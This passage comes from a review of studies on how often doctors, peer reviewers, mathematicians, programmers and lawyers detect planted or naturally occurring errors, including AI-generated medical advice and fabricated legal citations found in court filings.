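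The comparison group is a bigger problem. Those doctors had sound advice on all six cases, and no group worked without AI. A doctor who spots an inserted error, rightly rejects the recommendation and relies on her own judgement will still tend to score lower than a colleague who got the right answer from ChatGPT. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice.

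We can roughly estimate that the doctors with flawed advice scored about 62% for the leading diagnosis on the three cases with errors. This assumes that the published averages cover all six cases and that both groups did equally well where the advice was sound. The doctors with flawed advice therefore seem to have reached the right diagnosis more often than not, either because they rejected the advice or because they never read it.

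Every doctor in the trial had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, although Ashoo also writes that it made no difference. The same group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained doctors, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026, junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, or invented claims, in medical information from GPT-4o. According to Ashoo's summary, 13% of the clinicians found none, and they did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo doesn't say whether the investigators planted the hallucinations or used ones the model had produced unprompted, or whether the clinicians knew to look for them. A rate of 15.8% would be alarming if they were looking for errors,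 but less surprising if they had no reason to expect any.

### Wrong labels on patients

Clinicians can discover some planted errors only from their patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied this kind of error in two experiments with 223 doctors in all. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

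In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. The patients' labels made no difference to recovery in either experiment. At the end, the doctors rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each group.

| | Patients given the drug | Untreated patients the average doctor saw, out of 30 | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
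|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | about 3 | 70 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | about 13 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | about 7 | 68 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | about 19 | 47 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the doctors trusted the labels over the evidence in front of them. This seems a little harsh for the first experiment, because following the AI's labels deprived the doctors of the evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. The average doctor gave the drug to nearly all the "highly sensitive" patients, which left about three untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. With the "lowly sensitive" patients, the doctors had a proper comparison, and their average rating was almost exactly right.

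That defence doesn't work for the second experiment. The average doctor saw about 19 untreated "lowly sensitive" patients, about 13 of whom would have recovered, and still rated an ineffective drug at 47.

The disease was fictitious, so these doctors had no medical knowledge to draw on, and nobody had given them a reason to doubt the labels. It isn't clear that attributing the labels to an AI mattered much either. An earlier study by the same group found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly presenting the labels as an AI's work, so people may simply believe the labels they are given.

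### Automation bias and its rivals

Researchers often explain misses like these by *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The idea comes from aviation research. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who distinguish complacency, a general reliance on automated advice, from bias, which is adopting that advice without an independent check. They attribute both to how people divide their attention. On this account, doctors who miss an error could have caught it, but they checked less carefully because a machine had done the work.

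A miss alone is not evidence of automation bias. The clinician may not have known enough to see the problem, may not have had time to look, or may have noticed it and done nothing.

Detection rates can be very low even with no machine involved when people lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it, as in the acetaminophen simulation. Dudas and Barone also cite an earlier study in which medical students were told to search for prescribing errors and only 11% correctly identified them. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the case of the child with ketoacidosis, because practising primary care doctors can be expected to recognise that condition, yet 15 of the 20 left the stomach-virus advice in place. It is more plausible that they did not know the current vaccination guidance.

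Investigators need to know how clinicians would have done without the AI to tell ignorance from misplaced trust. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included a group without AI in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. Some students who followed the misleading explanations would presumably have reached the right diagnosis alone, so ignorance can't fully explain the errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result from an experiment on AI for medical images, in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline.

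Knowledge still seems to offer some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. As in the diagnosis trial, the higher figures come from readers who had correct advice, so the drop overstates the harm done by wrong advice. But a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have shown no such drop, unless the 12 mammograms were harder. Inexperienced readers probably rely on a suggestion partly because they are less sure of their own reading, in which case lack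 of knowledge and automation bias are not really alternative explanations.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation, though few investigators have tested it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, an expert switched from a correct judgement about whether the share was above or below 25% to the AI's wrong one. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not a miss rate. Experts made this switch about as often with time pressure as without it, although their estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. The doctors in the diagnosis trial had more than twelve minutes per case, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the results there either. It may still matter for doctors with a heavy workload in ordinary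 practice.

The acetaminophen simulation partly tests whether students noticed the overdose without acting on it. If many had spotted it but felt awkward about correcting a parent, some of them should have put it in their notes afterwards. But everyone who wrote the error down had also told the parent. Some students could have thought the overdose too trivial to mention in either place, but it is hard to believe that many did. The doctors in the first drug experiment don't seem to have been privately sceptical either, since after 60 patients they rated the AI's worthless classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability.

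The npj study's result on clinical stakes suggests that the junior clinicians weren't saving their effort for the cases that mattered, because then they should have caught more errors when more was at stake. Someone who doesn't know that a statement is false, or never thinks to question it, will miss the error whatever the stakes.

There is fairly good evidence that wrong advice makes clinicians do worse than they would alone. There is much weaker evidence that they would treat the same advice differently if it came from a colleague, as the word "automation" implies. Investigators could test this by giving clinicians identical faulty drafts and attributing half of them to a human.

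### Doctors who stopped the machine

In one realistic simulation, doctors mostly did not accept dangerous doses recommended by an AI, contrary to what some of these results on automation bias would suggest. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI then recommended its own doses, which the investigators had made dangerously high or low for two of the six patients.

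The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. So

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.5

which lies between the two doctors who judged the MEDEC notes. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but this includes doctors who did not stop the recommendation and only asked for a senior opinion. They asked for one in about 40% of cases even before seeing the AI's advice, so some of those requests may have had nothing to do with the unsafe dose.

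Several features of the simulation made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the result. The doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. They also had to state whether they would stop each recommendation, which made the exercise partly a checking task.

They had also chosen their own doses before they saw the AI's, and eye-tracking data suggest that this helped. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of these doctors, who looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704 when it was safe). Yet Festor and colleagues found that unsafe advice did not make the doctors look more at the chart or the patient monitor. They seem to have noticed that the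 AI's dose clashed with their own, without going back to the patient's data. Once they had decided, a nurse who argued for the unsafe dose from a script changed their minds only 5% of the time.

Clinicians deferred noticeably more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department. The doctors answering patients' messages were in this position, because they had a finished reply in front of them from the start.

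## How often do scientists and mathematicians find planted flaws in papers and derivations?

Scientists reviewing papers for medical journals have found between a quarter and a third of the serious flaws planted in them. Programmers, who can run the code, have found nearly all the planted bugs in one large set. Mathematicians are harder to score because they sometimes disagree about whether an argument is flawed.

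The figures for scientists come from experiments on peer review, the system in which a journal's editor asks researchers in the same field whether a manuscript deserves publication. A peer reviewer only has to judge the text, unlike the doctors who also had to answer patients. The main experiments date from 1998 to 2008, and each drew reviews from at least 200 people, while most of the medical audits had a few dozen participants at most.

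### Three experiments on peer reviewers

Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, supposedly relieved migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, of whom 203 replied. The average reviewer found about a third of the major errors. About two thirds of the reviewers missed that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

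| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). They took a paper the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

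The number of errors found varied widely around the average of two. Martyn (2011), one of the investigators, later described the experiment in *Peer review*, through an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. In the editor's account, a few reviewers found four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot" found none. Some reviewers wrote angry letters when they learned that the journal had tricked them.

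The largest of the three experiments, also at the BMJ, tested whether training improves reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) took three published trials of different ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, and changed the titles and anything that revealed where the research took place. They put nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part, about half of those the investigators considered. Everyone reviewed the first paper. Some then attended a one-day workshop, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that. Two researchers, who did not know each reviewer's group, read every review and counted the major errors it mentioned. Their counts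 agreed closely.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports results for 607 reviewers. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

The later averages come from a somewhat better group of reviewers, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 errors in it, against 2.67 for those who carried on. The errors in the second paper also seem to have been harder to spot, since the untrained reviewers found only 2.13 of them, so these numbers shouldn't be read as steady improvement. Training helped a little, at least for a while, and Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, also concluded in a review that training may slightly improve error detection.

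Reviewers also differed a good deal. On the first paper the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. If every reviewer had been equally likely to report any given error, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been more skilled, tried harder, or written down more of what they saw.

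In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. It means that the trial did not assign participants to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A large share of reviewers missed it, although it is one of the worst errors a trial can have.

Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps partly because of the papers chosen. Schroter and colleagues used trials of medical records and communication because these matter in every branch of medicine, but a heart specialist or a surgeon may know little of the earlier research on either. Reviewers need that knowledge to judge whether a study was worth doing, though they can recognise bad randomisation from a general knowledge of trials.

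The investigators had told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study, which could have affected the results in either direction. A reviewer may put less effort into a paper when no real author is waiting for a decision, or more when someone is checking the review. A few reviewers looked up the topic and found the original articles. Some then assumed the paper must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and searched harder for errors.

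The earlier BMJ experiment provides a partial check, because one of its five groups did not know it was in a study but was otherwise treated the same as one of the groups that did. The investigators found no significant difference between groups. With roughly 45 replies per group, they could have missed a modest effect, but a large one seems unlikely.

### Does one fatal flaw excuse the rest?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in the eight-error experiment, and she interprets its results differently. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of them and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never took up the offer. She did not know that the paper was a test,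 and she is sure that many other reviewers would also have written a quick paragraph recommending rejection and moved on to other work.

If she is right, the investigators counted errors as missed when reviewers had noticed them but not written them down. A reviewer who sees that a trial assigned its patients unfairly can reject it without listing eight more reasons. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. The detection rates from all three experiments are therefore minimums.

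But the published figures suggest that the detection rates are not far too low. The reviewers who rejected the paper listed the most errors, both in the migraine experiment and in the later BMJ one. They should have listed the fewest if stopping early were the main reason for the short lists. The 82 reviewers who recommended accepting or revising the migraine paper found, on average, only 27% of its major errors. Greenhalgh's explanation doesn't apply to them, and a reviewer who asks for revisions has every reason to mention what needs revising.

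Reviewers who rejected the migraine paper listed an average of about three of its 13 minor errors, slightly more than those who asked for revisions. Reviewers would be unlikely to list minor errors if they were quickly writing one decisive paragraph.

We can also work out the most that this objection could explain. Suppose that all 117 reviewers who rejected the migraine paper had noticed every one of its ten major errors and kept most of them to themselves. The average detection rate would then rise from 34% to 70%:

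(117 × 100% + 67 × 29.6% + 15 × 17.3%) ÷ 199 = 70%

Even on this very generous assumption, reviewers missed three in ten major errors. The true detection rate is probably much nearer to 34%, because most of these reviewers are unlikely to have seen ten serious errors, reported only four of them, and then added three trivial ones.

Greenhalgh's own review supports the same conclusion. She listed three fatal flaws in what she describes as a brief reply, while the average reviewer commented on two of the eight flaws that the investigators planted. If her three were all among those eight, she found more than the average reviewer even though she deliberately stopped early. If they were not, her score was lower than three.

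### Errors found and papers stopped

Greenhalgh also complains that the BMJ's staff saw peer review as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. This complaint is stronger, because an editor mostly wants to know whether to publish, and reviewers who find few of the errors can still recommend the right decision.

| | Major errors found by the average reviewer | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
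|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 34% | 59% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 29% | almost 70% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper, untrained reviewers | 24% | 76% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper, untrained reviewers | 30% | 74% |

Peer review worked quite well at keeping the second paper out of the journal. Its untrained reviewers found the smallest share of errors, but about three quarters of them recommended rejection. If an editor sent the paper to two of them, chosen at random, the chance that neither would recommend rejection is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%.

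Whether reviewers name the individual errors matters more after a paper is rejected. As the editor in Martyn's dialogue admits, authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal and will very probably get it published if they persist. They can fix only the flaws that someone has pointed out. Reviewers listed an average of 29% of the major errors in the first BMJ paper, and two reviewers chosen at random would together list at most 49%. The figure would be 49% if all nine errors were equally easy to spot, but it must be lower because reviewers tend to find the same easy ones. So about half or more of the major errors would remain when the authors resubmitted the paper.

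The rejection rates also overstate how well the reviewers detected errors. None of the three experiments included a sound version of the paper for comparison, so neither a false alarm rate nor d-prime can be calculated. The reviewers in the later BMJ experiment may have rejected some papers because they found trials of medical records dull. Sending half the reviewers the original, published versions would have shown how many rejections the planted errors caused.

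There is some direct evidence that recommendations depend on things other than the errors reviewers find. In the eight-error experiment, reviewers who did not know the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were half as high (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0). Callaham compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the reviewers' performance on a fictitious manuscript, and found that how often reviewers recommend acceptance is a poor predictor of how well they detect flaws. What reviewers think of a paper may also affect the errors they find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which reviewers found more errors in a trial report when it reported no difference between treatments.

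Reviewers of a paper with nine serious errors also have nine chances to object, and Schroter and colleagues say the BMJ would not normally send papers this poor out for review. If the first paper had contained only one of its nine errors, picked at random, the average reviewer would have had about a 29% chance of mentioning it, assuming the other errors neither helped nor distracted reviewers. That 29% figure is a better guide than the rejection rate to how well a reviewer would check a mostly sound text, such as a chatbot's answer with one wrong dose.

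### A false proof of a true theorem

A proof with an invalid step doesn't prove its theorem, however good the rest of it is, whereas a trial with a poor response rate may still be informative. The following is an attempt to prove that if the square of a whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n is also a multiple of 3.

1. Let n = 3m, where m is a whole number.
2. Then n² = 9m² = 3 × (3m²).
3. So n² is a multiple of 3, which proves the theorem.

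The algebra and the theorem are both correct, but the argument proves the converse of the theorem. The theorem is that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The argument starts from the assumption that n is a multiple of 3, which is the conclusion it should have proved, and derives that n² is a multiple of 3.

Replacing 3 with 4 exposes the mistake. If n = 4m, then n² = 16m² = 4 × (4m²), which is a multiple of 4, so the same three steps would lead to the conclusion that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is. That is false for n = 2, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. A sound proof has to use something that is true of 3 and not of 4. For instance, a number that isn't a multiple of 3 has the form 3m + 1 or 3m + 2, and the square of either leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. So if n² is a multiple of 3, n must be one as well.

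A reader who checks the algebra line by line will find no mistakes. To catch the error, the reader has to compare the first line with the theorem and ask whether the argument runs in the right logical direction.

Selden and Selden (2003) used this theorem to study how eight mathematics undergraduates judge proofs. They gave the students four arguments written by other students, only one of which was a valid proof. One of the invalid arguments proved the converse. The students' first judgements were right slightly less than half the time. By the end of the interviews, after going over the arguments again, they were right about four times in five, which is only slightly better than the 75% a student would have scored by calling all four arguments invalid. The errors occurred naturally, so this was not strictly a planted-error audit, and a sample of eight gives only a rough idea of how undergraduates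 do in general.

Weber (2008) watched eight professional mathematicians judge whether arguments were valid. Besides checking the logic line by line, they sometimes constructed a small proof to justify a step they doubted, and sometimes tested the step on particular numbers. How they checked also depended on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written the argument. An auditor who plants an error in a proof should therefore decide what to tell raters about its author, since a mathematician may fill a gap for a colleague that she would mark as an error in a student's homework.

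Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently searching for the unstated reason why the second followed from the first. That habit should help with errors like the one above, where every formula is correct and the mistake is in how the statements connect. But the mathematicians disagreed about whether some of the proofs were valid, even short ones.

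Inglis and colleagues (2013) then asked 109 research mathematicians whether a single argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. About a quarter judged it valid and the rest invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The investigators also showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds.

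A quarter of these mathematicians seem to have thought that the gap was small enough for a competent reader to fill. If they had merely overlooked it, most should have changed their verdict when somebody pointed it out. An auditor who treated the majority's verdict as the answer key would have mistaken this difference in standards for inattention. A planted error is a fair test in mathematics only if mathematicians would agree that it is fatal once they saw it, as they surely would with a proof of the converse of the stated theorem.

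### Worked solutions and computer code

The planted errors in the FindTheFlaws datasets are easier to adjudicate. For the university-level problems, Recchia and colleagues split each worked solution into numbered sentences to record exactly where the AI model had put the error and what wrong answer it led to. For the graduate-level science questions, they asked validators for errors that could fool even a reader with some training and time to search the internet. Each flawed solution also had to contain a clear first error that other experts would agree on.

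Neither set has scores for people. The table of baselines lists 93% for the university problems and 74% for the science questions, but these figures are for an AI model, not human experts. The model saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side and had to describe the first error. Even with that help, its description failed to match the experts' record on about a quarter of the science questions. Some of those mismatches must be the model's own mistakes. Others probably arise because an early slip carries through into later lines, and two careful readers may disagree about where it began. If so, giving credit only for naming the recorded first error would penalise some raters who understood what was wrong.

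The group did measure human experts on its other sets. Only the bugs in the first row of this table were strictly planted. Older GPT models made the other errors while answering questions or arguing for a particular answer, and they were sometimes asked to argue for the wrong one.

| What the experts judged | Flawed items caught | Sound items flagged | Same error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs with planted bugs | 98% | 1% | not measured |
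| Explanations of whether a program works | 92% | 7% | 60% |
| Legal arguments, sentence by sentence | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Arguments about grammar in Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Arguments about surgery (majority vote of three clinicians) | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 34% |

The programmers' score is by far the highest in any of these studies, with a d-prime of about 4.4, even though Recchia and colleagues had kept only bugs that a GPT-4 model from early 2023 missed. But the programmers had an advantage over peer reviewers. The instructions asked them to supply an input on which a faulty program fails, or four inputs that a sound program handles correctly. Running a program on an input can show at once whether it works, whereas a peer reviewer can't rerun a clinical trial to check its conclusions. The score is also a little too high,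 because the investigators excluded 15 of the 648 problems as unreliable, some of them because they were ambiguous.

Clinicians who judged answers to medical exam questions caught only 44% of the wrong answers, with a d-prime of about 1.3, even though they could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Lack of time can't explain this result. The model had failed most of these questions, and many were probably hard for the doctors too. On 97 of the original 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered agreed with the official answer, and the 44% excludes those questions.

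The scores for legal, surgical and Lojban arguments also leave out the hardest cases. Recchia and colleagues counted a sentence as flawed or sound only if enough of the original reviewers agreed about it. In law, where three attorneys read each argument, they set aside 103 of 522 sentences because only one attorney had objected. Readers may most need an expert's opinion on these sentences. An 82% detection rate on the rest doesn't measure how well a lawyer would do on a whole document.

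Experts who agree that something is wrong often disagree about what it is. The programmers rejected 92% of the explanations that gave the wrong verdict on a program, but their account of the error matched the recorded one only 60% of the time. (An AI model judged whether the accounts matched, so some of the mismatches may be its own errors.) When an explanation gave the right verdict for bad reasons, the accounts matched in only 26% of cases. Recchia and colleagues read through the failures and found that the programmers had often missed subtle errors in explanations whose conclusions were correct.

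These explanations resemble the backwards proof of a true theorem. A reader who already knows that the theorem is true, or that the program works, has less reason to examine the argument for it. When the conclusion is wrong, the reader knows there must be a mistake and can trace it back from there.

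## Do lawyers, judges and reviewers notice fabricated citations?

Lawyers, judges and peer reviewers have all let invented citations through, but nobody knows what share they catch. There seems to be no published experiment in which lawyers or judges reviewed a brief containing planted fake cases. The evidence is mainly naturally occurring errors that came to light, and in court these are mostly errors that somebody caught.

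Courts still rely on human review. New York has adopted a model rule that requires anyone who files a document written with AI to check that it contains no fictitious cases. Williams (2026) analyzes the state's rules in *From Process to Evidence* and points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often a tool fails but not how likely people are to notice.

### Experiments with altered citations

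The closest thing to a planted-error audit in law is a by-product of a test of AI models. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and briefs and altered some of them by substituting another case or changing only the page number. Three legal analysts with litigation experience judged 23 citations from the opinions and 23 from the briefs, without seeing the answers, to confirm that the altered citations no longer supported the text. Their verdicts matched the intended ones 88% of the time for the opinions and 84% for the briefs.

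These figures combine altered citations that the analysts rejected with sound ones that they accepted, so they are not detection rates. The figure for briefs is especially hard to interpret. All three analysts judged ten of those citations, and the published agreement statistics imply that 28 of their 30 verdicts were the same. An analyst who gave that verdict every time without reading anything would have agreed with the others almost perfectly. The verdicts on the court opinions were more mixed, roughly two to one, so the 88% is somewhat better evidence that the analysts could tell sound citations from altered ones.

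Some of the mismatches may also be errors in the answer key. If a citation moves from page 105 of a decision to page 112, the new page may support the same point.

Other experiments planted errors but tested only machines. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) altered citations in 500 excerpts from real appeal briefs, left another 500 excerpts unaltered, and had AI models look for the errors. They used briefs filed before 2022, so chatbots were unlikely to have written them. One of the models also found more than ten citation errors that the briefs' human writers had made and missed.

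Researchers have run experiments on lawyers as readers, but not on whether they notice fabricated citations. Harasta, Novotna and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, found that 75 lawyers and law students preferred documents they believed a human had written. That preference might make lawyers more suspicious of AI drafts, but the experiment did not measure whether they found more errors. The attorneys in FindTheFlaws looked for errors in arguments by GPT models, not in court filings.

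### Invented cases and misused ones

An American case citation works like an address. "500 U.S. 105" means page 105 of volume 500 of the Supreme Court's reported decisions. Anyone with access to the right database can check whether the case exists, without knowing any law.

Checking that a cited case exists will not catch a real case cited for something it does not hold. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking an AI research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case for one side, even though the case does not say that. A lawyer would have to read and understand the case to discover the error.

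Liu and colleagues divided citation errors into five types, based on real court filings. The last column gives the detection rates for GPT-5, an August 2025 model that could search a legal database and the web.

| Error | What a checker has to do | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | over 80% |
| The name belongs to a different case | Look up the citation | over 80% |
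| The quotation has altered words | Search the text of the decision | 95% |
| The decision does not hold what the brief claims | Read and interpret the decision | 83% |
| The page number is wrong | Read the cited page | 53% |

The rate for misstated holdings probably overstates GPT-5's ability. Many of those errors came from a separate collection of 300 AI-written statements about cases, of which 258 were false, so a checker that flags statements readily would do well there. GPT-5 did flag readily, and about 59% of all its flags were mistaken. The rate for wrong pages is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

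Verma supplied the text of the cited page, which removes that difficulty, but wrong pages were still hard for AI models to catch. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. Verma reports that the analysts' agreement with the answer key stayed high for every type of alteration, though a lawyer skimming the page could easily make the same mistake as the models.

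Looking up a citation can wrongly suggest that it is fabricated. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener, a large free database of American decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of these as errors. A person who assumed that any case missing from a free database was invented would make the same mistake. Lookup is easier in Canada, which has a single free database of judgments, and a tribunal there remarked that a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists.

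Looking up a brief's citations and reading the cited cases will not reveal a case that the brief should have cited but didn't. Williams notes that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research.

### Who catches invented cases in court?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the main record of fabricated citations in court, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

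The best-known case of fabricated citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000.

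Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected British entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. Because so many filers represented themselves, the first legally trained person to read the citations was often the opposing lawyer or the judge.

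There seems to be no count of who usually catches fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often catch them and judges sometimes do. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer noticed that six cases in the borrower's opening brief did not exist. The borrower's side kept adding more, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

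Opposing lawyers can also miss fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the court itself found the fabricated authorities. According to the ABA Journal, the other side apparently learned of them only when the court ordered the lawyer responsible to explain. The judges fined that lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay his opponents' legal fees, partly because they had not alerted the court. In a Mississippi case described in Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, both sides filed invented citations, and local lawyers signed off on both filings before the court discovered the fabrications.

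Judges have also missed invented cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an instance in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court noticed them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

### Why the court record gives no detection rate

The database doesn't measure what share of cases courts and lawyers catch, because a fake that nobody noticed leaves no decision to record. The 2,334 cases caught would be 93% of a true total of 2,500, but only 9% of 25,000. When the count stood at 206 in July 2025, Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more", according to an article on the MPR News site.

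The database also leaves out many catches, so it can't even provide a reliable count of them. It won't include a lawyer who finds and deletes an invented case in a colleague's draft, or one who persuades an opponent to withdraw a brief before the judge comments on it.

This makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Recorded cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of ChatGPT and found no steady improvement up to late 2025. In their test, 6.6% of GPT-5.1's case citations were invented or mismatched, compared with 1.2% for the best version from 2024. Models released since then may well do better. Courts may also be noticing a smaller share of the errors, or may have stopped writing about them, and recent decisions may not be in the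 database yet.

Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in recorded incidents up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. They may really be the most common type in filings, but they are also the easiest to prove, so they would probably top the list even if misrepresented precedents outnumbered them.

### Could not tell, or did not look

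A lawyer who misses an invented case has usually not looked it up, since a search would normally have exposed it. *Caveat Lector* (2024) predicts that experienced lawyers and judges will detect more AI errors than students. That is reasonable for misstated rules of law, but experience helps less with invented cases, because no lawyer knows every decided case and an unfamiliar name is not suspicious in itself. Unfamiliar names have become even less suspicious because newer models cite more obscure cases than GPT-3.5 did.

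People fail to check citations for different reasons. Several lawyers have told courts that they lacked time. The lawyers in *Mata* said that their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so a proper check would have taken some effort. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, the firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. Some people don't know that citations may be fabricated. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had already come across a fabricated citation said they checked more often. The students were reporting their own habits, however, and careful students may find more fakes because they check more.

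A study of debt cases offers better evidence on how much checking matters, because it includes errors that the court missed. Each year the Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases, a ruling for the creditor because the debtor never responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had law students check a random sample of 92 such requests in detail, with at least three students on each. The court had granted all 92, but six had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

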